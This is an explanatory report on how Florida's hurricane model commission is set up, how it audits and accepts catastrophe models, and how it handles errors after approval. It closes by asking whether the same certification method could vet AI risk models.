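# How insurance regulators certify catastrophe models, and whether the method could vet AI risk models

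## What a catastrophe model is and why regulators began to certify it

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that generates possible disasters, estimates the damage each would do, and calculates the resulting insured losses. Insurers use these models for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires because the events that could ruin an insurer happen too rarely for it to estimate their cost from its own claims records. Private firms build most of the models and keep parts of the design as trade secrets. When an insurer cites a model to justify higher prices, it is asking the regulator to trust a calculation that few outsiders can check.

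Certification is one way to deal with this. A public body publishes standards, examines a model against them, and decides whether insurers may use the model for a stated purpose. Florida has certified hurricane models since 1996. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, describes the state's process as probably the most detailed and rigorous in the United States.

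### From storm to insurance claim

Most catastrophe models share an architecture that begins with an event set, a list of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate (the average number of times a year it should occur). All the firms and university groups that submit models in Florida build their event sets from HURDAT, a federal record of Atlantic storm tracks that goes back to the 1850s. Heitfield notes that some give older storms less weight because they think those storms represent the present climate poorly.

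The hazard module then estimates the windspeed that each simulated storm would produce at each insured address. A storm track gives only a rough location and strength, so the modeller adds finer data on the terrain and uses engineering models to make the estimate.

The vulnerability module estimates damage from windspeed. It uses a vulnerability function, a curve that gives the expected damage ratio (the damage as a percentage of the cost of rebuilding) at each windspeed. Wooden and concrete houses have different curves, and some models also account for storm shutters or roof straps. Modellers base these curves on past claims, engineering studies and expert judgement, in proportions that vary by firm.

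Modelers must even decide what "damage" means. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which certifies the models, gives an example in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). An engineer judges a house to be 55% damaged but structurally sound. A claims adjuster may call the same house a total loss, because a local ordinance requires rebuilding once damage passes 50%. The commission wants models to estimate damage as the adjuster would, because insurers pay claims on that basis.

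The last module, the financial module, applies the insurance terms. Suppose a house would cost $300,000 to rebuild and the damage ratio is 20%. The loss before any policy terms apply, called the ground-up loss, is $60,000. If the owner bears the first $6,000 as a deductible, the insured loss is $54,000. The model repeats this calculation for every property and every simulated storm to produce a distribution of possible losses.

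### Loss cost, exceedance probability and probable maximum loss

Regulators and insurers read three main quantities from that distribution. The loss cost is the average yearly loss for a given amount of insured property, usually per $1,000, excluding the insurer's expenses and profit. The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a year will pass a stated amount, and its reciprocal is the return period. The probable maximum loss is the amount whose exceedance probability equals a small value the user chooses, such as 1 in 100.

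A toy model with three storms shows how the quantities relate. All its figures are invented.

| Insured loss from the storm | Yearly rate | Share of average yearly loss | Rate of a loss this large or larger | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0.05 | $0.05bn | 0.062 | about 16 years |
| $10bn | 0.01 | $0.10bn | 0.012 | about 83 years |
| $40bn | 0.002 | $0.08bn | 0.002 | 500 years |

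Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding the results gives an average yearly loss of $0.23bn. If the insured property is worth $100bn, the loss cost is $2.30 per $1,000. Losses of $10bn or more occur at a rate of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012 a year, or about once in 83 years on average, though two such storms could strike in consecutive years.

The 1-in-100 probable maximum loss is $10bn, because the yearly probability of losing at least that much is about 1.2%, while the probability of a $40bn loss is only 0.2%. The figure stays at $10bn for rarer thresholds until about 1 in 500, where it jumps to $40bn. A longer event set would include losses between these two amounts, so the figure would rise more gradually.

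Suppose the modeller has misjudged the largest storm, and its true rate is 0.004 a year instead of 0.002. The average yearly loss rises by about 35%, to $0.31bn, but the 1-in-100 probable maximum loss stays the same. A record that starts in the 1850s would be too short to show which rate is right, because the storm would come on average once in 250 years at the higher rate and once in 500 at the lower.

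### What Hurricane Andrew did to the claims record

Before the 1990s, insurers priced hurricane cover mainly from past claims. In *The Prediction Racket*, a doctoral thesis on Florida's hurricane insurance, Weinkle (2013) cites 1974 actuarial advice to average windstorm losses over at least 20 years. In the toy model, nearly four in five 20-year stretches would contain neither of the two larger storms. An insurer that averaged the claims from such a stretch would estimate losses of about $0.05bn a year, little more than a fifth of the true figure.

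Florida had just been through such a period, with few hurricanes striking in the 1970s and 1980s. Meanwhile, the state's insured coastal property grew from $332.9bn in 1980 to $871.7bn in 1993, according to Lecomte and Gahagan (1998) in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*. Old claims therefore came from years with few hurricanes and much less property to damage.

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992, and caused about $15.5bn in insured losses. The costliest hurricane before it, Hugo in 1989, had cost insurers $4.2bn. According to the rating agency A. M. Best, which Lecomte and Gahagan quote, many weather experts had believed that even the worst American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10bn.

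The largest companies survived because their parent companies had money. State Farm's home insurance company lost $4bn, and Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) reports that its parent had to inject emergency capital. Allstate paid out $1.9bn. *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), reports that this was $500m more than Allstate's profits from all its Florida business over 53 years.

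Smaller companies failed, though sources disagree on how many. Lecomte and Gahagan name nine that the storm bankrupted and a tenth that could not pay its share of the levy for the other nine companies' claims. Fortune counts twelve. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) gives an official figure of at least 11 and an industry institute's figure of at least 16 for 1992 and 1993 together. Lecomte and Gahagan's list is the easiest to check because it gives each company's name and surplus (the assets it held beyond its liabilities). Eight of the nine direct failures were Florida companies with surpluses between $1.4m and $4.4m. The failed insurers left more than $400m in unpaid claims. By early 1993, another 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies.

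In *Catastrophe Models*, a presentation to fellow actuaries, Simons (2012) concluded from Hurricane Andrew and two other hurricanes of the period that industry claims data are not a credible basis for pricing rare events. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research in 1987, made the same complaint in PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012), saying that the industry "tended to look at what just happened versus what could happen".

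Bad data were only part of the problem. An industry research council had shown in 1986 that a hurricane could cost more than $10bn. Weinkle finds that insurers paid little attention, partly because they were competing for customers in a growing housing market and partly because investment income made up for low prices. They might have ignored a better model in 1991 too. Shoddy construction also made Andrew's losses 25% to 40% higher than people generally expected.

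### Rival models and the fight over prices

Hurricane Andrew made the modellers' reputation. Clark's firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13bn, when early industry projections were around half that or less. Insurance Journal dates the estimate to the hours after landfall, while Weinkle dates it to just before. Either way, it was a good estimate, but the storm's track was largely known by then. It therefore tested the model's treatment of wind, buildings and policy terms, but not the yearly rates in the event set, on which insurance prices depend just as much.

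Insurers nevertheless took the models to Florida's regulators and asked for large rate increases. State law barred rates that were excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and by the models' estimates existing rates were far from adequate. The insurance commissioner, Tom Gallagher, resisted, arguing that customers should not pay all at once for the industry's past mistakes. He said he would make insurers "crawl back up the hill to profitability over a period of several years".

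The legal test could not decide the matter by itself, because a price is excessive or inadequate only in relation to an expected loss, and the expected loss now depended on which model the regulator believed. The choice of model still matters a good deal. Heitfield compared seven models that all had Florida's approval in 2021. In the riskiest quarter of the state's ZIP codes, the lowest projections were about the same as the average projection for the next-riskiest quarter. Since the modellers had much the same data, he attributes the differences mainly to their assumptions and judgement.

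Loss estimates also differ between models when the storm is the same. If Hurricane Andrew struck today on the same track, two large modellers estimate that insured losses would be roughly $100bn and a third estimates $70bn, according to Insurance Journal. Since the storm is the same in each case, the gap must come from later in the calculation or from the property data.

Disagreement between catastrophe models costs customers money. Heitfield estimates that if the models' projections had been 10% less dispersed in 2021, a typical Florida homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year. He suggests that insurers may charge extra when they do not know which estimate to trust, or may pick the most pessimistic approved model to justify a higher price.

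Some scholars doubt that better modelling can settle such disputes. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) traces them to the assumptions that science can accurately measure the risk and that this measurement should dictate the price. Arguments about who should pay then become technical disputes over estimates. Weinkle goes further and argues that the models serve simply as political tools where nobody can judge their scientific quality.

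### The statute of 1995

Florida's legislature took the opposite view, that experts could judge the models. In 1995 it created the Florida Commission, an independent panel of experts. The law, titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* in the Florida Statutes, rests on the premise that nobody can tell whether rates are excessive or inadequate without reliable projections of hurricane losses. It declares a public policy of encouraging the most sophisticated actuarial methods. Under the law, expert evaluation is meant "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" and to bring immediate and continuing improvement to the methods used to set customers' rates.

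The Florida Commission had to adopt initial methods or standards by the end of 1995 and specify acceptable models or ranges of results by July 1, 1996. It met both of these short deadlines. The state's Department of Insurance had already rejected some of the first models the Commission considered. By December 1997 the three main commercial models had passed, but according to Lecomte and Gahagan, it was still unsettled how far the Department would approve prices that relied on them.

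Acceptance had less legal force then than it does now. The 1999 Florida Statutes allowed an insurer to use an accepted method in a rate filing, its application to charge certain prices. The current law requires insurers to use accepted methods without modifying or adjusting them.

### Prices and capital

The early dispute was about prices, but regulators also check models to decide how much capital an insurer must hold to avoid insolvency. Prices depend mainly on the loss cost, while capital requirements depend mainly on the probable maximum loss. In the toy model, an insurer that collected exactly $0.23bn a year for claims would collect enough to cover its average losses over the centuries, but the first $10bn storm would bankrupt it unless it had capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) to cover the difference.

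After Hurricane Andrew, for example, Florida set up an association as a home insurer of last resort. In the fall of 1996, its 1-in-100 probable maximum loss was $4.8bn. By February 1998, it had moved most of its policies to private companies and the figure had fallen to $2.75bn, which it had arranged financing to cover.

The two uses also give an insurer opposite incentives, because a pessimistic model helps it justify higher prices, while an optimistic one lets it hold less capital. The Florida Commission's original mission statement covered only prices, and the Commission added probable maximum loss in 2009. European and British regulators address capital by approving internal models, which are insurers' own models for calculating the capital they must hold.

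### The question for AI

Judgements about dangerous AI systems rest on similar chains of estimates. An AI hazard proxy is a benchmark, task or trial, such as a virology exam, whose result stands in for an AI system's ability to help cause serious harm. An AI risk model is a chain of estimates that turns proxy results and other inputs into a probability or size of harm. As with catastrophe models, outsiders must decide how far to trust a number produced by people who may have a stake in it.

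Florida's certification process uses published standards, required disclosures, on-site audits and sensitivity tests. Hurricane modellers can draw on more than a century and a half of storm tracks and on claims from the storms that struck, but AI risk modellers have no comparable record. Whether a process like Florida's could vet AI hazard proxies and AI risk models therefore depends on which of its steps would work without one.

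## The certifying body: members, powers and independence

The Florida Commission has twelve seats. Five go to the holders of particular posts, and three officials appoint people to the other seven. The table combines the rules in the Florida Statutes with the membership list in the Florida Commission's report of November 1, 2025.

| Seat | Who fills it | November 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Consumer Advocate, who represents policyholders | Holder of the post | Filled |
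| Senior manager of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund | Holder of the post | Filled |
| Head of Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, or a designee | Holder of the post | Filled |
| Director of Emergency Management, or a designee | Holder of the post | Filled |
| Actuary on the Catastrophe Fund's advisory council | Holder of the post | Filled |
| Actuary who handles property rate filings at the Office of Insurance Regulation | Director of that office | Filled |
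| Structural engineer with expertise in wind damage | Governor | Filled |
| Actuary at an insurer with at least 1% of the state's homeowner premiums | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |
| Professor of insurance finance | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |
| Professor of statistics | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |
| Professor of computer system design | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |
| Professor of meteorology who specializes in hurricanes | Chief Financial Officer | Vacant |

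The engineer and the four professors must work full time for Florida's state universities. Members receive travel expenses but no pay, and nobody can sue them over their decisions.

The heads of Citizens and the Catastrophe Fund vote on models that affect their employers' finances, as does the insurer's actuary when that seat is filled. Citizens is the state's insurer of last resort and files rates like other insurers. The Catastrophe Fund is a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, and it relies on accepted models to set the premiums it charges them.

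### The auditors and the budget

The members all have other jobs, so the Professional Team does the detailed examination. In November 2025 it had eleven people: three meteorologists and two specialists in each of statistics, actuarial work, computing and building damage. They audit each model at the modeller's premises and advise the Florida Commission, but have no vote.

The State Board of Administration, which runs the Catastrophe Fund, pays for all this as one of the Fund's administrative costs, and modellers do not pay the people who examine them. Insurers pay premiums into the Fund, so they and their customers bear some of the cost indirectly. The Board also holds the Professional Team's contracts. A March 2025 presentation by the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund (2025) listed a request for qualifications from consultants to the Florida Commission among the Fund's recent activities.

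The State Board chooses the Florida Commission's chair each year and approves its budget, but has no authority over the Commission's findings. The Board's three trustees are the Governor, the Attorney General and the Chief Financial Officer. Two of them also appoint a total of six Commission members.

### Open meetings and closed sessions

Florida's open-meetings law, known as the Sunshine Law, covers the Florida Commission. Even an email between two members about a matter that may come to a vote counts as a meeting, which requires public notice and public access. A court reporter transcribes the public sessions, and members vote by roll call. Those present must vote unless they have a "special" conflict of interest, which means that they, a relative or a business associate could gain or lose money directly from the decision.

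The law makes an exception for trade secrets. Private modellers were unwilling to explain their methods in front of competitors, so the law lets them do this in a closed session. The Florida Commission records the session but does not release the recording. Members and auditors hand their notes to the modeller before leaving the room, and no one may vote until the public session resumes.

These closed sessions were scheduled to take up just over half of each private model's hearing. The Florida Commission's *Agenda* (2025) for June 11–13, 2025 gave each model a 20-minute public overview, two hours of closed discussion, and 90 minutes of public review and voting.

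### What a finding does

The statute requires the Florida Commission to make findings on whether models are accurate or reliable but does not define either word, so the Commission wrote its own definitions. A model is accurate if it meets the current standards, and reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. The Commission adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts, because the models project losses from storms that have not happened.

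These findings bind insurers, who "may not modify or adjust" an accepted model in a rate filing. Suppose an insurer believes that an accepted model overstates damage to the houses it insures by 10%. It cannot take 10% off the projected losses, but it can switch to another accepted model with lower projections. For flood insurance, the statute expressly allows an insurer to use a straight average of several models' results, but it has no such provision for hurricane insurance.

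Acceptance also expires. For all the models in the Florida Commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026), it expires on November 1, 2027. Insurers may keep using a model in rate filings for 120 days after that date, in this case until February 29, 2028.

The findings also bind the state, though less strictly, because the State Board must use accepted methods or models "to the extent feasible" when it sets the Catastrophe Fund's premiums. A finding can therefore affect both what an insurer charges its customers and what it pays the Fund for protection.

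The power to approve prices belongs to the Office of Insurance Regulation, the state's insurance regulator, and a separate body called the Financial Services Commission, not to the Florida Commission. According to the statute's statement of intent, insurers must use the Florida Commission's standards unless a preponderance of the evidence shows that the insurer applied them wrongly. This exception covers errors in the insurer's use of a model, such as entering the wrong construction type for a group of houses, but not new disputes about the quality of the model itself.

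A modeller whose model fails can appeal, but the appeal goes to the Florida Commission itself. The legislature also exempted the Commission's standards and processes from chapter 120, the state's administrative procedure law, on the grounds that they are not final agency action. The exemption is surprising because insurers must use the models accepted through those processes.

### Five empty seats

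In January 2025 the chair was a statistician from Florida State University and the vice chair was the insurer's actuary, according to the Florida Commission's *Commission Members* (2025). The Chief Financial Officer fills five seats, including these two, and all five were empty by May 22.

This happened because members whom the Chief Financial Officer appoints may serve only until that officer's own term ends. By June 2025 Florida had been without a Chief Financial Officer for several months, as The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported, and the five members had become ineligible.

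In January 2011 the Florida Commission canceled a meeting because a newly elected Chief Financial Officer had not yet filled the same five seats, according to the law firm Colodny Fass (2011) in *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Canceled*. In June 2025 the Commission went ahead with its meeting, which began with the election of a presiding chair. Over three days it accepted all six models on the agenda.

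The vacancies left seven members, and the quorum is seven, a majority of the twelve seats. Every remaining member or a designee therefore had to take part, in person, online or by phone. A majority of those present decides each vote, so four people could approve a group of standards, compared with the seven needed when all twelve members are present.

The missing expertise may matter more than the arithmetic. The Florida Commission votes separately on six groups of standards: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer. In June 2025 its seats for meteorology, statistics and computer design were vacant. The Professional Team had seven specialists in those fields, so the remaining members could get expert advice but had fewer colleagues able to challenge it.

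There is no clear sign that the vacancies changed a result. All six organizations had also passed under the previous standards, so their success in 2025 was not surprising. But the list of accepted models, which records only outcomes, cannot show whether the missing members would have asked harder questions or demanded a separate vote on a doubtful standard.

The vacancies also affected the writing of new standards. The computer expert's seat was empty on October 28, 2025, when the Florida Commission adopted the next standards that modellers must meet. According to the *Agenda* (2025) for that meeting, the Insurance Consumer Advocate chaired the committee on statistical standards and the Catastrophe Fund's chief operating officer chaired the one on computer standards. The new standards include one on modellers' use of artificial intelligence and another on AI-based software engineering.

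By November 1, 2025, Florida again had a Chief Financial Officer, Blaise Ingoglia, but the five seats were still vacant. A membership list from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) shows them still vacant on August 25, 2026, at least 15 months after they fell empty. The statute sets no deadline for filling them. The emergency management director and the Office of Insurance Regulation's actuary were both replaced during this period, and none of the lists from the period shows either seat as vacant.

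### The charge of regulatory capture

Weinkle argues in her 2013 thesis and a 2020 article in *Regulation and Governance* that insurers and modellers help shape the science the state uses to judge them. Her argument is a version of the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to oversee it.

The Florida Commission's rules partly support this argument. Insurers and modellers may join the committee meetings that draft new standards, and under the rules consensus among everyone taking part is "desirable". Members of the public may join too, but anyone outside the Commission who wants a change must supply the exact wording and an explanation of the problem ten business days ahead, which is far easier for a modelling firm than for a homeowner.

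Other rules protect modellers' commercial interests. The review must not restrict competition among them or hold back innovation. If the Florida Commission wants one modeller to publish more about its methods, it must ask the same of every modeller. This is fair to the firms, but the Commission cannot require more from one modeller alone, even if it doubts only that firm's model.

The Florida Commission has safeguards against favoritism. Modellers may not privately contact its members or the Professional Team about a review, and state staff handle communications between them. Roll-call votes put each member's decision on the record. The Professional Team audits the model itself, so members do not have to rely on a sales presentation. Members may also attend an audit as observers and question the modeller separately.

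These safeguards work best against a single modeller seeking special treatment. They do less to counter interests that all modellers share, such as keeping standards easy for existing models to meet. The ban on private contact even has an exception that lets a committee chair, working with state staff, contact a modeller to clarify or refine proposed changes to standards. The conflict rules are also narrow. The Florida Commission accepts that general conflicts are "inherent" in its members' expertise, and disqualifies people only for special ones.

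The panel accepted all six models it reviewed in June 2025. A captured panel would do that, but so would a strict panel reviewing six competent modellers. The corrections that auditors demand before a vote are better evidence of whether the panel is independent, because they show how much the review requires of modellers.

Pressure could come from elected officials as well as from industry. Officials have reason to prefer models that keep premiums low, as the fight over rates after Hurricane Andrew showed. In June 2025, five of the seven remaining members worked for the state government or for its insurer of last resort. The vacancies left no insurer's actuary among the members, but they also meant the loss of four academics who did not answer to the officials setting or defending insurance prices.

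### A model the state can inspect

Florida also has its own hurricane model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The state paid researchers led by Florida International University to build it, so that regulators would have a model whose workings they could see. The Office of Insurance Regulation uses it to check the losses that insurers project in their rate filings. According to Louis Law Group's *Case Law Update*, Citizens must also consider the model when setting windstorm rates, once the Florida Commission has validated it.

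The public model goes through the same review as the private ones. It has passed under all eleven sets of hurricane standards since 2006, most recently on June 13, 2025. Outsiders can hear more of its review, however, because the trade-secret exemption covers only private companies. The June 2025 agenda lists no closed session for the public model, although it set aside two hours for the topics that private modellers discuss in closed session.

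A public model makes regulators less dependent on the firms they oversee. If an insurer's projected losses are far above the public model's, the regulator can ask about the difference, although the difference does not show which model is wrong. Comparing the models can reveal different assumptions, but it cannot make up for storms missing from the federal record that they all use.

It also creates a conflict, because the state is examining a model it paid for. The five academic members must come from the same state university system as the model's lead institution. A professor who voted on a colleague's work would not have a special conflict unless money was directly at stake.

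### Choices in founding a certifying body

Anyone setting up a similar body must decide whether to rely on outside experts or civil servants. Experts bring knowledge that a regulator's staff may lack, and modellers will find their criticism harder to dismiss. But qualified experts may be hard to find, especially under rules as narrow as Florida's, which require the meteorologist to specialize in hurricanes and teach full time at a state university. Civil servants are easier to replace and can work on reviews full time, though they may have less freedom to accept a model that leads to unpopular prices. If experts hold the votes, staggered terms would prevent one politician's departure from emptying five seats at once, and members could stay on until their successors arrive.

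Funding involves a similar compromise. Fees put the cost on the modellers who benefit from certification, and income rises with the number of models to review. But a body with only six applicants might hesitate to reject one if doing so would lose it a sixth of its income. General public funding removes that pressure but lets politicians control the budget. Florida uses money from its Catastrophe Fund, which insurers pay into. This spreads the cost across the industry without tying it to any one modeller's success, but has the drawback that the fund also uses the models.

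The founders must also decide whether the body's findings will be binding. Binding findings settle a scientific dispute once instead of in every rate case, and give modellers a strong reason to submit to review. But if the body approves a faulty model, every insurer using it must keep the fault in its filings until the modeller corrects it or the insurer changes models. Advisory findings let a regulator act on new evidence sooner, but also let each side reject a finding when it dislikes the resulting price.

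Florida requires insurers to use a model from an accepted list but lets them choose which one. This avoids making every price depend on one model, but an insurer can still pick the model whose results suit it best. A regulator with its own model can more easily detect this.

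## The audit, the vote and changes after approval

A modeller that wants Florida's approval submits its model in November and gets a decision the following spring or summer. The Florida Commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, so even a model that has passed many times must go through the review again every two years.

### The submission and its signatures

A Florida requirement can have four parts. The standard is the rule itself, and a disclosure is a written answer that the modeller must make public. An audit item is something the auditors will inspect, and a form is a table of results that the modeller fills in. The edition the Florida Commission adopted in October 2025 has 38 standards. For each one, the modeller must explain how its model complies, and restating the rule does not count.

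Experts must then sign seven forms certifying the contents, one for each of the six groups of standards and one for the editing of the document. The signatories include a licensed engineer, an actuary and specialists in statistics, meteorology and computing. Their signatures make named professionals answerable for the model, but are not an independent opinion of it, because the signatories may be the modeller's employees or consultants.

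### Missing answers and advance questions

The Professional Team, the hired experts who audit the models, first checks the submission for what the Florida Commission calls "deficiencies", which are missing, unclear or contradictory answers. Commission members agree on a list of deficiencies at a public meeting and set a deadline for corrections. A modeller that misses the deadline drops out of the review and must wait for the next edition of the standards, unless the chair grants an extension for unusual circumstances.

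The table shows five models that the Florida Commission considered at its meeting on January 3, 2025. The figures come from its *Professional Team Reports* (2025) on Moody's, Verisk, CoreLogic (now Cotality), Impact Forecasting and Florida International University, which leads work on the state's public model.

| Modeller | Audit dates in 2025 | Deficiencies | Change in average statewide loss cost from the previous accepted version |
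|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | March 3–6 | 2 | +1.2% |
| Verisk | March 24–27 and April 3 | 3 | +8.1% |
| CoreLogic | April 7–10 | 3 | +3.75% |
| Impact Forecasting | April 22–25 | 1 | +20.1% |
| Florida International University | May 27–29 | 4 | +0.8% |

Most of the deficiencies were simple omissions. Verisk left out its analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael, and Impact Forecasting left cells blank in a table of storm rates. CoreLogic supplied no results for one of the software platforms its model runs on. Moody's, CoreLogic and the university each left the same set of building categories undefined, so the instruction may have been unclear. All five modellers corrected their deficiencies on time.

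The auditors then send the modeller a pre-visit letter with detailed questions. In 2025, many of these were about maps showing how loss costs had changed since the previous version. For instance, the auditors asked Verisk how changes to its simulated storms could alter loss costs by up to 25% across several counties. Verisk attributed the increase to Hurricanes Ian and Nicole, which both struck Florida in 2022. In the Florida panhandle, Hurricane Sally in 2020 had raised the frequency of storms in the previous version. The frequency fell again when Verisk added two seasons in which no hurricane made landfall there.

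CoreLogic gave a similar answer. Its update for the 2022 and 2023 seasons raised the frequency of Category 4 hurricanes in southwest Florida by 33%. Even with more than a century of storm records, one or two new hurricanes can change local loss costs considerably.

### The on-site review

A visit usually lasts four days. Five auditors attend, one from each discipline, and the modeller brings the staff they may want to question. Verisk's list of participants had 48 names and CoreLogic's had seven. The modeller must have its source code, engineering data and new insurance claims ready for inspection. If the modeller has been audited before, the auditors concentrate on what has changed and examine only selected parts of the rest.

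The auditors also supervise tests of the model and watch it run live. The Florida Commission requires this because a modeller could otherwise recalibrate its model "solely for producing desirable results". The modeller receives the instructions and input data for the forms long before the visit, so it could adjust a copy of the model until the results looked right, report those results, and sell insurers a different version. A live run makes this much harder because the auditors control the test and see the results as the model produces them.

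A live run is less useful against a modeller that designed its model around the published tests from the start, because the model would produce the same results in front of the auditors as it did in the submission. The auditors therefore also need to look at the code, the data and the reasons for each assumption.

The auditors may react to a correction that the modeller proposes, but they must not tell it how to correct a problem. This leaves the modeller responsible for the design, and the auditors do not later have to judge their own suggestions.

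### What the auditors found in spring 2025

At the start of its review, Verisk reported that it had used the wrong set of historical storms to fill in four forms, including the one for statewide average loss costs. It had supplied corrected forms on March 20, four days before the review began.

The auditors then wanted to understand the order of the surface wind calculations in Verisk's model. The order can matter when one adjustment depends on the result of another. They checked the source code and found that it followed the method in Verisk's documentation, but they had not reached a consensus when the visit ended on March 27. Their report attributes this to travel schedules. The Florida Commission's chair granted another day, and the review continued online on April 3. The auditors also asked Verisk to explain the method to the Commission's members in the closed session.

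At Florida International University, the auditors questioned the assumption that all manufactured homes are single-wide. The modellers replied that insurers' data rarely include the size of these homes. They also argued that a home twice the size and value suffers about twice the damage, so the damage ratio is about the same. For example, $10,000 of damage to a $50,000 home and $20,000 of damage to a $100,000 home both give a ratio of 20%.

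The university also corrected a flowchart with labels that did not apply to the hurricane model. More seriously, some of the model's data were old. The model estimated repair costs from 2008 data, and the modellers had used no damage observations from after 2004 to validate its predictions for interiors and utilities. The auditors discussed both points and found that the model met the standard. The standard sets no age limit for such data and requires only that their age be "justifiable", so the outcome depends heavily on the auditors' judgement.

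The auditors' review of Moody's included a correction to the direction of a percentage change in the hazard component. The mistake was in the documents, as it was with Verisk's forms and the university's flowchart. In all five reviews, the modeller confirmed that the model itself had not changed since the submission. The audits may still have improved the models indirectly, because a modeller that expects an inspection has good reason to look for errors beforehand.

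### A second visit, the hearing and an appeal

If a modeller cannot correct a problem during the visit, it has seven days to request a second visit. It must send revised documents within 60 days of the request and at least a week before the auditors return. The Florida Commission's *Professional Team Reports* for 2021 and 2023 record second reviews of Karen Clark & Company, the modelling firm Clark now runs, in two successive cycles. The 2025 report lists only one visit, from February 3 to 6.

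A modeller that disagrees with the auditors can argue its case before the Florida Commission. It can also withdraw, but it must then wait for the next edition of the standards.

The auditors give the modeller a draft of their report at the end of the visit. The modeller can correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. If the auditors dispute that a passage is a trade secret, they put the passage in a sealed envelope, which staff open at the Commission's closed session. The final report must include any disagreement among the auditors about compliance.

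At the closed session, the modeller goes through the slides it showed the auditors. If its trade-secret material differs significantly from what the auditors saw, the Florida Commission must suspend the review until they have examined it. The session does not need a quorum, although the later vote does, so the rules do not guarantee that everyone who votes has heard the confidential evidence.

The modeller then explains in public how it meets each standard, with evidence. Members usually vote on each group of standards as a whole, but any member can require a separate vote on a particular standard. A model must pass all 38 standards to be accepted.

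After a rejection, the modeller has 30 days to appeal, and the Florida Commission must meet within 60 days of receiving the appeal. If members agree to reconsider, they vote separately on each standard in question. They can also reopen standards that the model already passed if new information casts doubt on them. If the appeal fails, the modeller must wait for the next edition of the standards.

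### Failures and the pass rate

The clearest failure on record is from May 2007. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), whose hurricane models now belong to Moody's, had submitted a model based on a five-year forecast of hurricane activity. The auditors concluded that it did not meet several standards. According to Claims Journal (2007), RMS could have requested a second visit or presented the model to the Florida Commission, but it withdrew the model before any vote.

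PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) describes the model as "rejected". The outlet's earlier article, *Fla OKs EQECAT AIR Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007), also uses that word, but explains that RMS withdrew the model after hearing the auditors' opinion. That opinion was enough to stop the model even though the auditors have no vote.

RMS complained that the Florida Commission was not adapting to newer methods. In June 2007 the Commission accepted a revised version of the RMS model that used the average number of hurricanes since 1900, as its standards required. The dispute was over whether a short-term forecast should be allowed as a basis for prices. An audit could show that RMS had departed from the standards, but not whether the standards were right.

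Modellers have otherwise had a long run of approvals. PropertyCasualty360's *AIR Hurricane Model Gets Florida Stamp of Approval* (2013) reported that AIR Worldwide, now part of Verisk, had met the standards consistently since 1996. Colodny Fass reported that every model at the May 2017 meeting passed. Cotality (2025) said its June 2025 approval was its 20th in a row since 1997.

This near-perfect pass rate covers only models that reached a vote. Their modellers had seen the standards about a year before the submission deadline, received the auditors' questions in writing and had a chance to correct mistakes before the vote. A modeller with a weak model would normally repair or withdraw it by then. Withdrawn models are harder to find because the Florida Commission posts the final submissions of accepted models on its website. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how strict the review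 is. Second visits, like Karen Clark & Company's in 2021 and 2023, are better evidence, especially if the corrections change the loss costs.

A pass also does not show that a model's projections are correct. The Florida Commission accepted the previous version of Impact Forecasting's model in July 2023, according to its list of *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2021 Hurricane Standards* (2025). It also accepted the version that followed in 2025, which projected average losses 20.1% higher. Impact Forecasting attributed most of the increase to changes in the hazard component, and much of the rest to new estimates of how easily buildings suffer damage. New data may well justify the increase.

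### Errors after approval

A modeller must notify the Florida Commission without delay if it discovers that the model its clients use differs from the approved one. It must explain the cause, give the date of the discovery and provide results from both versions. The chair then consults at least three auditors, and they classify the difference by its effect on losses.

| Type | Loss costs | Probable maximum loss | Consequence |
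|---|---|---|---|
| I | No change in any ZIP Code | No change | The modeller documents the difference and keeps its approval |
| II | A change of no more than 1% in any ZIP Code | Any change leaves the rounded third significant digit the same | The modeller has 14 days to revise the model, or faces suspension |
| III | A change of more than 1% in at least one ZIP Code | A change in the rounded third significant digit | Immediate suspension, then withdrawal of approval if the modeller does not revise the model within 60 days |

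A Type II or Type III correction also goes to a meeting of the Florida Commission. If members accept the revised model, it replaces the old one and keeps the same expiry date. A modeller that loses its approval after a Type III difference can appeal.

Suppose the approved model gives a loss cost of $5.00 per $1,000 of insured property in one ZIP Code, but the version in use gives $5.04. The difference is 0.8%, which is Type II if no other result differs by more. At $5.06 the difference is 1.2%, which is Type III, and the Commission suspends the model immediately. For a house insured for $300,000, the three loss costs mean average yearly losses of $1,500, $1,512 and $1,518, so a difference of $6 a year in one ZIP Code can decide whether the model is suspended.

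This threshold tests whether the modeller is still supplying the model that the Florida Commission approved. It is low compared with the uncertainty in any hurricane model because even a small unexplained difference could be a sign of a larger problem with version control.

The rule for probable maximum loss can produce odd results because it depends on rounding. If a model's 1-in-100 loss changes from $52.34bn to $52.36bn, the figure rounded to three significant digits goes from $52.3bn to $52.4bn. This is a Type III difference, even though the loss has changed by only 0.04%. A change from $52.26bn to $52.34bn is four times as large, but it is Type II because both figures round to $52.3bn. A percentage limit, like the one for loss costs, would avoid this.

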